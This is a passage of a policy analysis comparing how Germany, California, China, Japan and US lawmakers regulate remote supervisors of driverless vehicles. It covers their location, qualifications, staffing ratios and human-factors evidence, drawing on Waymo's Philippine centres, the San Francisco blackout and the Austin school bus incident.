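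Tesla calls its staff remote assistance operators, but according to its letter, in the same collection as Interiano's, they may take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Under California's definition, anyone doing this is a remote driver and would need a permit. Some of these operators work in Palo Alto, California, but help cars in Austin, Texas. They don't need a Californian permit for this work because California's regulations cover vehicles on Californian roads.

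### Training in China and Japan

China's national guidelines treat remote supervisors as transport workers. Safety officers, whether aboard or remote, must know traffic law and be trained in automated driving and in the kind of transport they work in. They must also hold the professional qualification for that kind of transport, but the guidelines don't require a degree. A remote officer for driverless taxis therefore comes under the rules for the taxi trade, whereas the German supervisor qualifies as an engineer.

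Japan requires a supervisor for driverless vehicles, but the supervisor does not need a driving licence, because in law the vehicle has no driver and the supervisor does not replace one. The amended Road Traffic Act, in force since April 2023, lets a company run Level 4 services with a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. The company must train its staff and designate a supervisor for the operation, who either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely.

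The Japanese supervisor's duties explain why this can work. A remote supervisor must check that the monitoring equipment works and end the vehicle's run if it doesn't. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send staff to the scene. None of these duties requires being able to steer, although knowing the traffic rules would still help. Germany requires a licence because its supervisor may have to approve a breach of a traffic rule or drive a defective car away at walking pace.

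### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

On 3 February 2026, Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. In the letter to Waymo's chief executives, Markey (2026) complained that the public knew little about these workers, including whether they were in the United States. The next day, at a Senate committee hearing, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed that some were in the Philippines. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Buddy Carter, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, raised the same concern.

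On 17 February, Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote that the company had four assistance centres: one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in different Philippine cities. About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement of the same date, put the fleet at 3,000 vehicles.

Waymo employs the Philippine assistants through contractors but supervises them itself. According to McNamara's letter, they must have a valid Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English, and pass drug tests. They learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive. All Waymo assistants also take colour vision and spatial recognition tests and must requalify every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification at once and must retrain before handling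 another live request.

Waymo keeps the most difficult work in the United States, where a team of senior assistants responds to crashes, speaks to the police and arranges towing. The Star reported that only this team can move a stopped vehicle. Its tool can move a stranded car onto the hard shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but by February Waymo had used it only in training.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that only Waymo, of the seven companies, had remote staff abroad. The report described the practice as a risk to safety, security and privacy.

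#### Delay and distance

Markey's first safety argument is that distance slows communication. According to Waymo's own figures, a signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and about 250 milliseconds between a car and a Philippine one. McNamara replied that the route through the network matters more than physical distance. Waymo's two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart, yet their delays are the same.

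Figures from other companies suggest that he is at least partly right. At Motional, which has no staff abroad, information takes 300 milliseconds to get from the car to the assistant, longer than Waymo's typical figure for the Philippines. May Mobility's average is between 100 and 140 milliseconds, but its worst case is 500 milliseconds.

The extra delay from working overseas hardly matters for remote assistance. A signal takes about 0.2 seconds longer to travel to the Philippines and back than to Michigan and back. The assistant needs several seconds to look at the images and answer, and the car remains in control during that time. Markey's office cites research in which a delay of 0.3 seconds could make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

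In remote driving, however, delay is a danger. Germany allows a total of 0.2 seconds for the image to reach the driver and her command to reach the car. The image alone would take longer than that to reach a driver in the Philippines. A driver at one of Waymo's American centres would also exceed the limit once her command had travelled back to the car, so a limit on delay would address the danger better than a rule about national borders.

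#### Licences and local knowledge

The second safety argument, made by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one because the rules of the road differ. For instance, American traffic must stop for a school bus that has its stop sign extended, and a licence test abroad may not cover this. The office points to a case, examined by federal accident investigators, in which a Waymo car illegally passed such a bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. However, the office raises but does not answer the question of whether that assistant had an American licence, so the case is not evidence against overseas staff in particular.

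American licences are also an imperfect test of whether an assistant knows the local rules, because each state issues its own and an assistant in Michigan who helps a car in California may never have driven there. A test on the local rules, with questions about school buses and kerb markings, would check this knowledge more directly, wherever the assistant lives. Waymo trains its assistants on such rules, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what the training covers.

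Requiring a driving licence also excludes some people who might do the job well, since being unable to press a pedal does not affect a person's judgement of a camera image. Motional told Markey's office that a few of its operators have no American licence because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. Under California's rules, they could not work as remote assistants there unless they held a licence from another country.

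#### Security and the reach of the law

In his February letter, quoted by Capitol Releases, Markey warned that hostile actors might physically take over a centre abroad, "potentially granting them driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Waymo answers that its assistants have no such control because they only give advice, which the car can reject. According to McNamara's letter, assistants log in on company devices with a hardware key, Waymo encrypts the connection, and each assistant can open only the tools they are certified to use. In 2025, the German testing company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including its cybersecurity, and spent several days at one of the centres.

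If the system works as Waymo describes, an intruder could not steer a car into a wall but might still cause serious trouble. California requires every remote assistant to be able to immobilise a car, and stopping hundreds of cars at once would block a city's streets. But an intruder in Michigan could do the same, and Markey's report gives no example of weaker protection at the Philippine sites. The report does establish that centres abroad may come under foreign law on cybersecurity and data protection. American regulators have less power over pictures of American streets and passengers once those pictures are abroad.

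The same difficulty applies to the assistant herself. A court that wants to question an assistant who gave a car bad advice can reach her much more easily in Michigan than in the Philippines, where it would probably need help from the local authorities. This seems a better reason for a location rule than delay, though neither Markey's report nor Waymo's letter dwells on it. The assistant's location matters more in a system like Germany's, which depends on a named individual, than in California, where the department regulates the company and can act against its permit wherever the assistant is.

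#### Jobs

Markey also made a labour argument. "It's another thing when the jobs just go completely overseas," he said at the hearing, according to Futurism. A driverless taxi already replaces a local driver, and a centre in the Philippines moves some of the remaining work abroad.

McNamara replied that the assistants are few compared with the mechanics, electricians, cleaners and depot staff whom the service employs in each city. He also said that Waymo uses centres abroad because it wants round-the-clock cover as it expands to other countries, and that it intends to keep a mix of local and international staff. Tesla's letter, by contrast, described its American assistance centres as a source of good jobs. A legislature can legitimately consider the labour argument, but it has no bearing on whether the cars are safe, so a rule made for this reason should not count as a safety measure.

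### Where the law requires supervisors to be

The AFGBV's conditions for keepers and supervisors do not limit where a supervisor may sit during regular service, a surprising gap in a system that relies so much on a natural person. During trials of driverless functions, however, she must be on site. In practice, a German operator also needs some qualified people near its cars to move defective ones. The engineer or helper who approves manoeuvres could work abroad as long as the connection is reliable and she meets the other conditions.

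California's two sections on remote staff do not restrict where those staff work. The California DMV requires companies to record which jurisdiction issued a remote assistant's licence, but it does not limit which jurisdictions are acceptable. A Philippine licence therefore seems to be acceptable.

On 31 March 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for vehicle safety, to investigate the companies' remote operations (Markey, 2026). His office also announced a bill that would set stricter rules on location, delay, qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). According to Donnelly's blog post *Remote assistance operators*, the bill would require remote staff to be in the United States and hold a local driving licence.

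A separate House bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, covers driverless commercial vehicles, chiefly lorries. According to the text quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026), it would require remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers to be "physically located within the United States" or one of its territories. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the House's plans would also require remote drivers, and assistants who do part of the driving, to hold the qualifications and licence for commercial vehicles. Time spent monitoring a driverless lorry would count as driving time under the federal limits on working hours.

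The location rule would change nothing at Aurora, whose assistants all work in Texas and Pennsylvania. The rule on working hours might affect it, because its assistants work 12-hour shifts and federal law generally limits lorry drivers to 11 hours of driving. Waymo's robotaxis would probably fall outside the bill, although the dispute began over Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

The table sets out the requirements for regular service. The last row shows the House bill as drafted.

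| Role | Education or experience | Training | Licence and record | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: technical supervisor | Engineering degree or state technician's certificate | Manufacturer's course | Licence for the vehicle's class; certificate of good conduct; no more than three penalty points | No limit in the ordinance |
| Germany: helper | Three years in transport or the motor trade | Manufacturer's course at least yearly, with a practical test | Licence for the vehicle's class if approving manoeuvres or driving | No limit in the ordinance |
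| California: remote driver | None | Company's course and certification for each task | State permit; licence held for three years; no more than one violation point; no conviction for driving under the influence in ten years | No limit |
| California: remote assistant | None | Company's course and certification for each type of request | Valid driving licence | No limit |
| China: remote safety officer | Professional qualification for the type of transport | Automated driving and the relevant transport work | As the professional qualification requires | No limit in the national guidelines |
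| Japan: designated supervisor | No degree | Operator's course | No driving licence needed | In the vehicle or at a remote monitoring post |
| US House bill: remote staff for driverless commercial vehicles | None known | Further training or licence endorsements possible | Commercial licence for those who do part of the driving | United States or its territories |

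## How many vehicles one person may supervise

A remote supervisor cannot help one robotaxi while she is busy with another, so China requires at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Germany and California set no ratio. German law requires that someone be able at all times to deactivate a car and approve its manoeuvres, and California requires companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds. In February 2026, Waymo had about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. That is probably enough assistants on an ordinary day, but it can be far too few when a single event makes many cars send requests for help at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025.

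### China's ratio of one to three

In CSET's translation, the national guidelines require the ratio of remote safety officers to vehicles to be "no less than 1:3". A company with 300 driverless taxis therefore needs at least 100 officers. The taxis must stay within designated areas, and the city government must approve the arrangement.

The guidelines otherwise require an officer in each vehicle, so a taxi company can cut its number of officers by two thirds by moving them to a control room. The exception covers only "fully autonomous" taxis, while "highly automated" ones must have an officer on board. But "highly automated" is the Chinese standard's name for Level 4, which is how robotaxi companies usually classify their cars, so cities that allow taxis with no officer on board presumably interpret the categories loosely.

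The guidelines also don't specify which officers count toward the ratio. Staffing one desk day and night takes about four employees working 40 hours a week. If a company could count every officer it employs, it could report a ratio of 1:3 with one officer on duty for every 12 or 13 taxis. Presumably the city settles this when it approves the service. Cities can also set stricter requirements than the national ones, so the ratio may differ between Wuhan, Beijing, Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

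According to Human Progress (2026), a website about long-term improvements in living standards, the Chinese requirement has since loosened. However, CSET knew of no later national version of the guidelines when it translated them in October 2025, so any loosening before then was probably local or informal.

### Germany's "at all times"

The AFGBV does not specify a number of vehicles per remote supervisor. Instead, the authority must withdraw its approval of an operating area if it learns that deactivation and approval are no longer possible there at all times, or that the keeper no longer has the required staff and equipment.

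"At all times" more naturally means that the control room must always be staffed and connected, and that a car may have to wait for the supervisor. A strict reading would require one supervisor per car, since any two cars might need her at the same moment. That can hardly be intended, because the ordinance allows an authority to approve an operating area for several identical vehicles together without requiring a supervisor for each. The ordinance doesn't say how long a wait is acceptable.

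Approving manoeuvres also takes much more staff time than deactivating cars. One person could deactivate a hundred cars with a single command, if the software offers one. But she has to assess each proposed manoeuvre separately, because every car is on a different street in different traffic. A large fleet will run short of staff to approve manoeuvres long before it runs short of staff to deactivate cars.

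A German authority could set its own ratio. It may attach conditions to an approval at any time to ensure that the keeper has the staff the ordinance requires, and it may inspect the keeper at any time. One federal state might therefore limit each supervisor to ten cars while another sets no limit.

The approval procedure is less suited to preparing for a disaster. When the authority decides whether the streets are suitable, it must disregard unforeseeable circumstances such as force majeure, and a city-wide power cut could well count as one. This exclusion doesn't cover staffing, so the authority could still ask how the keeper would cope with a hundred requests at once, but the ordinance doesn't require it to.

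Germany's limit of one vehicle per remote driver was easier to set than a limit for technical supervisors, because steering takes the driver's full attention for the whole journey. A technical supervisor's work comes in short bursts, so the right number of vehicles depends on how often they come and how long they last.

### California's time limits

California sets no ratio for remote assistants either. The state's DMV receives the company's explanation of its staffing and a safety case, which must cover response times for remote assistance and may state the expected fleet size. An official could use these to object that the staff looks too small for the fleet, but the regulations set no minimum staffing level.

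The 30-second rule, which has applied since July 2026, covers the emergency telephone line and the voice link on the car. Whoever answers must know the car's situation, so a recorded message or a call-centre worker with a script would not be enough.

When officials declare an area off limits, the two-minute rule gives a company two minutes to order its cars to leave, but the cars don't have to be out by then. The California DMV worded the rule this way after commenters objected that its draft went further than the state law behind it. In its public announcement, the department used stricter language, saying that any car already inside the zone "must exit", which a car stuck in traffic can't do.

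These limits don't cover requests from the cars. If a robotaxi waits behind a lorry for 20 minutes because every assistant is busy, the company has broken neither the 30-second rule nor the two-minute rule. A company could meet both rules by reserving a few people for the telephone and automating the order to the fleet, without adding anyone to help the waiting cars.

### How many people companies employ

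Waymo said on 17 February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles, which works out to about 43 vehicles per assistant. The 70 include the senior American team.

Some reports describe the 70 as the number of remote assistants Waymo employs, rather than the number on duty at once. Keeping 70 positions filled around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40-hour weeks, so Waymo would have about ten cars per assistant employed. The number of cars driving per assistant on duty is also below 43 whenever part of the fleet is parked or charging.

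Waymo's assistants work as a shared pool rather than each watching 43 particular cars, according to the company's letter to Senator Markey, which was published together with Interiano's. A car's request goes to any free assistant certified for that type of problem. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the assistant then returns to the pool. The car resolves the vast majority of its requests itself before an assistant answers. Pooling uses staff more efficiently than fixed assignments do, just as a bank serves customers more efficiently with one queue for all its counters.

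In the same letter, Waymo refused to disclose its ratios of operators to vehicles, calling them confidential business information, but that day it published the two figures needed to calculate the average. It still has not disclosed how the ratio varies by hour and by city, which would be more useful to know. Waymo must have these numbers, because it plans its staffing from forecasts of requests by city, time of day and expected mileage.

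In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles per remote worker now and 26 by 2035. The gap between six and Waymo's 43 may partly reflect whether one counts employees or occupied desks. The predicted increase is plausible either way, since cars are needing less help. A worker at the Chinese company Pony.ai told Wong that its robotaxis used to stop behind a parked vehicle and wait for guidance, but now usually drive round it. At Motional, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026.

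Passengers will still need help from people, though, and better driving software does little to reduce this work. Pony.ai's staff remind riders to fasten their seat belts and calm those frightened by a U-turn. During a series of pop concerts in Guangzhou in 2026, many first-time riders pressed the service button to ask where to put their luggage or whether they could change the destination.

### Calculating the workload

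The number of people busy at a given moment depends on three quantities:

people busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × hours per request

Suppose a fleet has 3,000 vehicles, each vehicle needs help once an hour, and each request takes one person 30 seconds. On average, 25 people are busy at any moment (3,000 × 1/120 of an hour). The rates here and in the table are illustrative, not measurements from any company.

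| Situation | Vehicles | Requests per vehicle per hour | Time per request | People busy on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 3,000 | 1 | 30 seconds | 25 |
| Ordinary hour, with an investigation of each stop | 3,000 | 1 | 3 minutes | 150 |
| Power cut in one city | 800 | 30 | 1 minute | 400 |

The second row shows that a legal duty that isn't about staffing can still change how many people a fleet needs. If the German duty to investigate and document each stop raised the average time per request from 30 seconds to three minutes, the same fleet would need six times as many people.

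A fleet of 3,000 cars that keeps 25 people busy on average needs more than 25 on duty, because requests come unevenly. If the cars need help independently of one another, the variation is modest. The number of busy people would rarely exceed 40, so 40 assistants could cover 75 cars each with hardly any waiting. A fleet of 30 cars that needed help equally often would take up only a quarter of one person's time on average. It would still need two people on duty in case two cars needed help at once, which is 15 cars per person. A single legal ratio for both fleets would be too strict for the large one or too lax for the small one.

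Real request rates are hard to obtain. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered Markey disclosed how often its assistants step in. The Californian filings that Hubbard analysed give a partial figure for Waymo, whose remote team helped cars that had stopped in the state about 73 times an hour in the third quarter of 2026. That work would occupy little more than one person on average if each case took one minute, and six even if each took five.

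These figures exclude other states, busy hours and requests from cars that did not stop, so the real workload is higher. Still, 70 people seem to give Waymo ample spare capacity in normal conditions. The Chinese ratio would require 1,000 people for the same fleet.

### The San Francisco power cut

The third row of the table is different because the cars' requests for help are no longer independent of one another. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

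That evening, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. At first they mostly drove on without help, according to Waymo's testimony to the city's legislators, reported by The Voice of San Francisco. As the blackout continued, the cars reached more dark signals and sent more requests, until the assistants could no longer keep up. Cars then waited in the road for answers.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) puts the number of robotaxis at more than 1,500, but the same car could have stopped several times, so the number of cars was probably lower. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks had to retrieve vehicles 62 times, and emergency crews moved two more.

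The illustrative figures in the table help explain how a queue can get so long. With enough staff, each of the 800 cars would drive for a minute, spend a minute getting help and then drive on, so half the fleet would be receiving help at any moment, which would take 400 people. If there were only 70 people, Waymo's worldwide number two months later, and they had nothing else to do, they could give 70 answers a minute. Each car would then get an answer about every 11 minutes and spend more than nine minutes waiting for every minute of driving. At any moment, about 660 of the 800 cars would be stopped in the street, waiting for help.

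The stopped cars also make the problem worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, pointed out in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant may approve a path for one car only to find that it is blocked by a second car, which is waiting for a different assistant. Someone has to clear the cars in the right order. A shared pool of assistants is efficient on a normal day but poorly suited to this task, because it handles each request as a separate job.

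The emergency telephone line also failed. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one of them waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Since July 2026, the limit has been 30 seconds. According to the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of the hearing, the same surge of requests that delayed help for the cars also slowed answers on the line. If the 30-second rule had been in force and Waymo had reserved staff for the line, fire crews could have had the cars in their way dealt with first, though the other cars would still have had to wait. Firefighters also told the hearing that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even when somebody reaches them.

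Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure (Fortune, 2025). This seems right for the individual cars, since a car that stops and asks for help when it is unsure is doing what its designers intended. The company's mistake was to keep sending out more cars than it could help in those conditions. But the software contributed too, because it decided when a car should ask.

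Waymo eventually paused the service in the affected area, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since given the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions with fewer requests. This reduces the number of requests per car, which was the figure that grew most. If each of the 800 cars in the table sent one request an hour instead of one every two minutes, about 13 people could handle them.

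Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said at the hearing that the company analyses demand closely and can add assistants to match. The blackout is evidence that it could not add them fast enough in December. An update written for power cuts will also be of limited use in an earthquake or a flood.

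Bad weather can create the same kind of surge as failed traffic lights. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, Pony.ai's robotaxis correctly pulled over by themselves, but they all needed attention at once. Wong describes how one of the company's remote workers then spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. German law would have required those calls.

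### The Wuhan stoppage

China's fixed ratio did not prevent a mass stoppage in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped, some of them in traffic lanes on elevated roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) says that police began receiving reports from the public at 8:57 p.m. and went to the cars with transport officials and company staff.

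A passenger named Lu spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of a ring road while lorries drove past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which the system automatically hung up on his repeated calls from the car's screen. He eventually reached customer service by calling an ordinary telephone number.

If Apollo Go had enough officers on duty to meet the national ratio, at least 33 people were responsible for those 100 cars. Three cars each should have been manageable, even with every passenger calling at once. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a system failure, not a shortage of staff. When a fault prevents the cars from moving, extra remote staff cannot clear the road, and they can reassure passengers only if calls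 still get through.

The Wuhan incident shows that an operator can nominally have enough supervisors and still leave a passenger without help, but it doesn't test whether one person can cope with three cars. By late April, the Chinese authorities had responded by suspending new robotaxi licences and stopping companies from adding driverless vehicles, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

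### Fixed ratios or response times

The main advantage of a fixed ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting people and cars. It also requires the company to hire a reserve of supervisors before anything goes wrong. With one person for every three cars, the fleet of 800 in the power-cut example would have 267 supervisors, and each car would wait about one minute for help. With 70 supervisors, each would wait more than nine minutes. Even 267 supervisors would be too few, but traffic could probably keep moving.

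The reserve is expensive, though. In an ordinary hour, with one 30-second request per car, about seven of the 267 supervisors would be busy at any moment. The other 260 would have nothing to do, and people who wait too long may respond less well when they are needed. Experiments on supervising several vehicles examine this problem. A ratio also applies equally to good and bad software. A company that halved its cars' need for help would have to employ as many supervisors as before, so the rule gives it no reason to make the improvement.

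Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that standards for remote staff should depend on how much autonomy a company has achieved, with the strictest standards for cars without a safety driver aboard. The same reasoning weighs against setting a single ratio of vehicles to supervisors for all driverless cars, since they differ greatly in how often they need help.

A limit on response times is closer to what other road users care about. A bus driver stuck behind a robotaxi cares how soon it will move, not how many assistants the company employs. The company can meet the limit with more staff, better software or fewer cars, and it has an incentive to find the cheapest combination. Lawmakers also don't need to revise the limit as the cars improve.

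But a company can meet a time limit for a year and still be unprepared for a blackout, and the regulator may not find out until one leaves cars stopped all over the city. A strict time limit also gives an assistant with ten cars waiting a reason to click "approve" before she has looked properly at the images, and a rule that measures only speed would count that approval as a success. Waymo already measures whether its assistants' answers are correct as well as how long they take.

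A limit on response times seems better than a fixed ratio of cars to supervisors, provided it covers requests from the cars as well as calls from officials. California could add a maximum wait for a car that is blocking a traffic lane. The company would have to show in a realistic drill that it can meet the limit when many requests arrive at once, and inspectors would check the quality of a sample of answers. A fixed ratio would still make sense for a new operator, because nobody knows yet how many requests its cars will send.

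Such a rule would also need to specify what happens when requests arrive faster than staff can handle them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. A legal duty to stop accepting new rides once requests have waited longer than a set limit would turn this practice into a requirement. The duty would have to take effect while the cars can still reach a parking space without help.

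## How well people supervise vehicles from a distance

Lawmakers who allow driverless cars assume that a person miles away can look at a few camera images, understand the street and decide well. Experiments suggest that people do this fairly well when the car does the driving and offers them a choice of paths. They do worse when they must draw the path themselves, help several cars at once or steer in real time. In a few cases in accident files, the remote person made the mistake. In January 2026, a Waymo assistant in Michigan told a car that a school bus had no active signals, although the bus's red lights were flashing, and the car drove past it.

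### Understanding a street from cold

The woman who approved the robotaxi's path round the lorry had not been watching that street a moment earlier. A driver in the car would have seen the lorry pull up, and might have noticed a child walk behind it or heard a motorcycle coming. Situation awareness is psychologists' term for knowing what is nearby, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mutzenich (2022), in a doctoral thesis on how long remote operators need to build it up, argues that they will inevitably have less of it than somebody in the vehicle.

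The usual way to give a remote supervisor time is to stop the car first. Motional told Senator Markey, in a letter published with Interiano's, that its assistants typically deal with cars that are stationary or moving very slowly. Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) also note in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* that starting from a standstill eases the time pressure. Some pressure remains, since drivers stuck behind the robotaxi may be sounding their horns.

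According to Waymo's letter, assistants answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and the time spent looking. They may not understand the scene that quickly. An assistant can see at a glance that a lorry is blocking the lane, but needs longer to work out whether it is about to move off. No image taken after the car stops will show a child who has already gone behind the lorry.

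Remote supervisors also have a limited view. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), researchers tried to compensate for this with a vest that vibrated to indicate where a hazard was. Eighteen people from Cranfield University in England wore the vest while they watched a simulated vehicle through four cameras and reported hazards. In one scenario the vehicle was on the ground with eight others around it, and in another it was in the air among 14 drones at three heights. Participants only had to report hazards, so the study tested whether people notice a hazard but not whether they would then make the right decision about it.

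### Several vehicles at once

In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how people cope when more than one car needs help. At a simulated control desk, 23 participants guided automated cars through motorway roadworks. Between one and four cars needed guidance at the same time, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. The cars handled speed and collision avoidance themselves.

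Participants guided the cars by drawing a path with the mouse, clicking a series of points that the software joined up, or picking one of up to three paths that the software suggested. After each round they rated their workload on a 20-point scale. Drawing scored 9.7, clicking points 8.0 and picking a suggested path 6.1. Cars also kept closest to the middle of their lanes when participants picked a suggested path.

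The number of cars also made a difference. The table shows averages across all three ways of guiding. The last column shows how far each car strayed from the middle of its lane, compared with the result for a single car.

| Cars asking at once | Workload (20-point scale) | Straying from the lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | baseline |
| 2 | 7.8 | 17% more |
| 3 | 8.9 | 34% more |
| 4 | 9.5 | 25% more |

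Going from one car to two accounted for more than half of the added workload. With two or more cars waiting, participants spent over a quarter of their viewing time on a side panel showing a car they weren't guiding. They also missed the time limit on more requests, especially when they had to draw paths for four cars.

These results favour the German procedure, in which the supervisor approves a path that the car proposes. But a person who can approve a path with one click can also approve it without looking properly. The experiment wasn't designed to detect this, because Colley and colleagues did not mix dangerous proposals with sensible ones to see who would reject them.

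Researchers at Coventry University found that monitoring five vehicles kept the work efficient without overwhelming the supervisor, according to IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* This is consistent with the finding that four simultaneous requests are hard work, because most of the monitored vehicles will need nothing at any given moment.

Other researchers doubt that one person should help individual vehicles while overseeing a fleet. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites the argument that nobody can do both at once, because understanding one vehicle's surroundings takes too much attention. In its framework, a fleet manager therefore oversees the fleet and passes each problem to a remote operator, who handles only one vehicle. In a small fleet, the same person could switch between the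 two roles.

Waymo's pool of assistants resembles the second half of this arrangement, since each assistant handles one request at a time. A Chinese safety officer supervising three taxis is closer to what the framework warns against, because while she guides one taxi through a blocked junction, she has little attention left for the other two.

### Long quiet periods

People are poor at watching for things that rarely happen. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. This is a good reason not to rely on a remote supervisor watching a screen all day in case a robotaxi misreads a worn road marking.

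A supervisor who waits for requests doesn't have to spot problems, because the car alerts her, but she may have to go from idleness to full concentration within seconds. The *NAVI Research Poster* (2025), from Iowa State University, lists passive fatigue, the tiredness of having too little to do, among the risks for remote operators. It also says that researchers had studied queues and people thoroughly but not how queues affect the people who serve them, and the team's own pilot had two participants.

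Without such research, companies set working hours and breaks by their own judgement. May Mobility gives assistants ten minutes off after every 75 minutes of work. A typical shift at Tesla has seven and a half hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and a lunch break, and software checks for signs of inattention. Aurora's 12-hour shifts include lunch and other breaks. These arrangements probably don't all keep people equally alert.

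Unnecessary requests may also dull attention. Waymo's cars send requests for help even in some situations where they could confidently go on. This is sensible for the car, but assistants see many requests that turn out not to need them and could easily come to treat the next one as routine. According to Sauvain, who interviewed the project's leaders, the Swiss Federal Roads Office's report on minimum requirements for remote driving covers the related problem of filtering out false alarms, as well as how much network delay a remote driver can manage.

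### Delay when a person steers

The evidence on delay comes mostly from remote driving, where delay does the most harm. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), researchers had people (ten, judging by the statistics) steer a mobile robot under six levels of delay. Speed and accuracy both showed their first statistically significant drop between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds, and accuracy kept falling as the delay grew.

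Those figures are consistent with the 300 milliseconds that Markey's office cites as potentially dangerous for remote driving. They don't prove that 200 milliseconds is safe, because an experiment with ten people can miss a small effect. A car is also heavier than most robots and far more dangerous when it goes off course.

*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) tested a real vehicle and found that the network causes only part of the delay. Over about 250 seconds of driving, the lag between the driver's steering commands and the vehicle's response was low overall but reached 750 milliseconds at times, partly because the steering mechanism itself took time to respond. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 kilometres an hour. At that speed, a vehicle travels about 4 metres in 750 milliseconds, compared with more than 10 metres at 50 kilometres an hour.

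A remote driver must also judge distances from a screen. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes a field test in which participants, mainly students, remotely drove a full-size vehicle round an obstacle course three times, using a different display each time. The researchers counted collisions and measured how close participants stopped to a marked line, which depends on how well they can tell where the front of the vehicle ends. Remote drivers have to infer this from the images rather than learn it by sitting in the vehicle, as ordinary drivers do.

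Remote assistance is much less sensitive to these problems. Colley and colleagues argue that leaving speed and braking to the car removes or reduces many of the dangers of delay. If the scene changes while an assistant is looking at it, the car should detect the change when it checks before moving.

### The school bus in Austin

That check did not help in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026, when a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus that was loading students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

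A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent its remote assistance centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had driven past, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

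It is unclear from the NTSB's account which images the assistant had or how long they looked at them. A still image can capture a flashing light at a moment when it is off, although the stop arms should have been visible. Other traffic may also have misled the assistant, since four cars had just driven past the bus as if its signals were off. The assistant was at one of Waymo's American centres, so the longer communication delay to the Philippines cannot explain the mistake.

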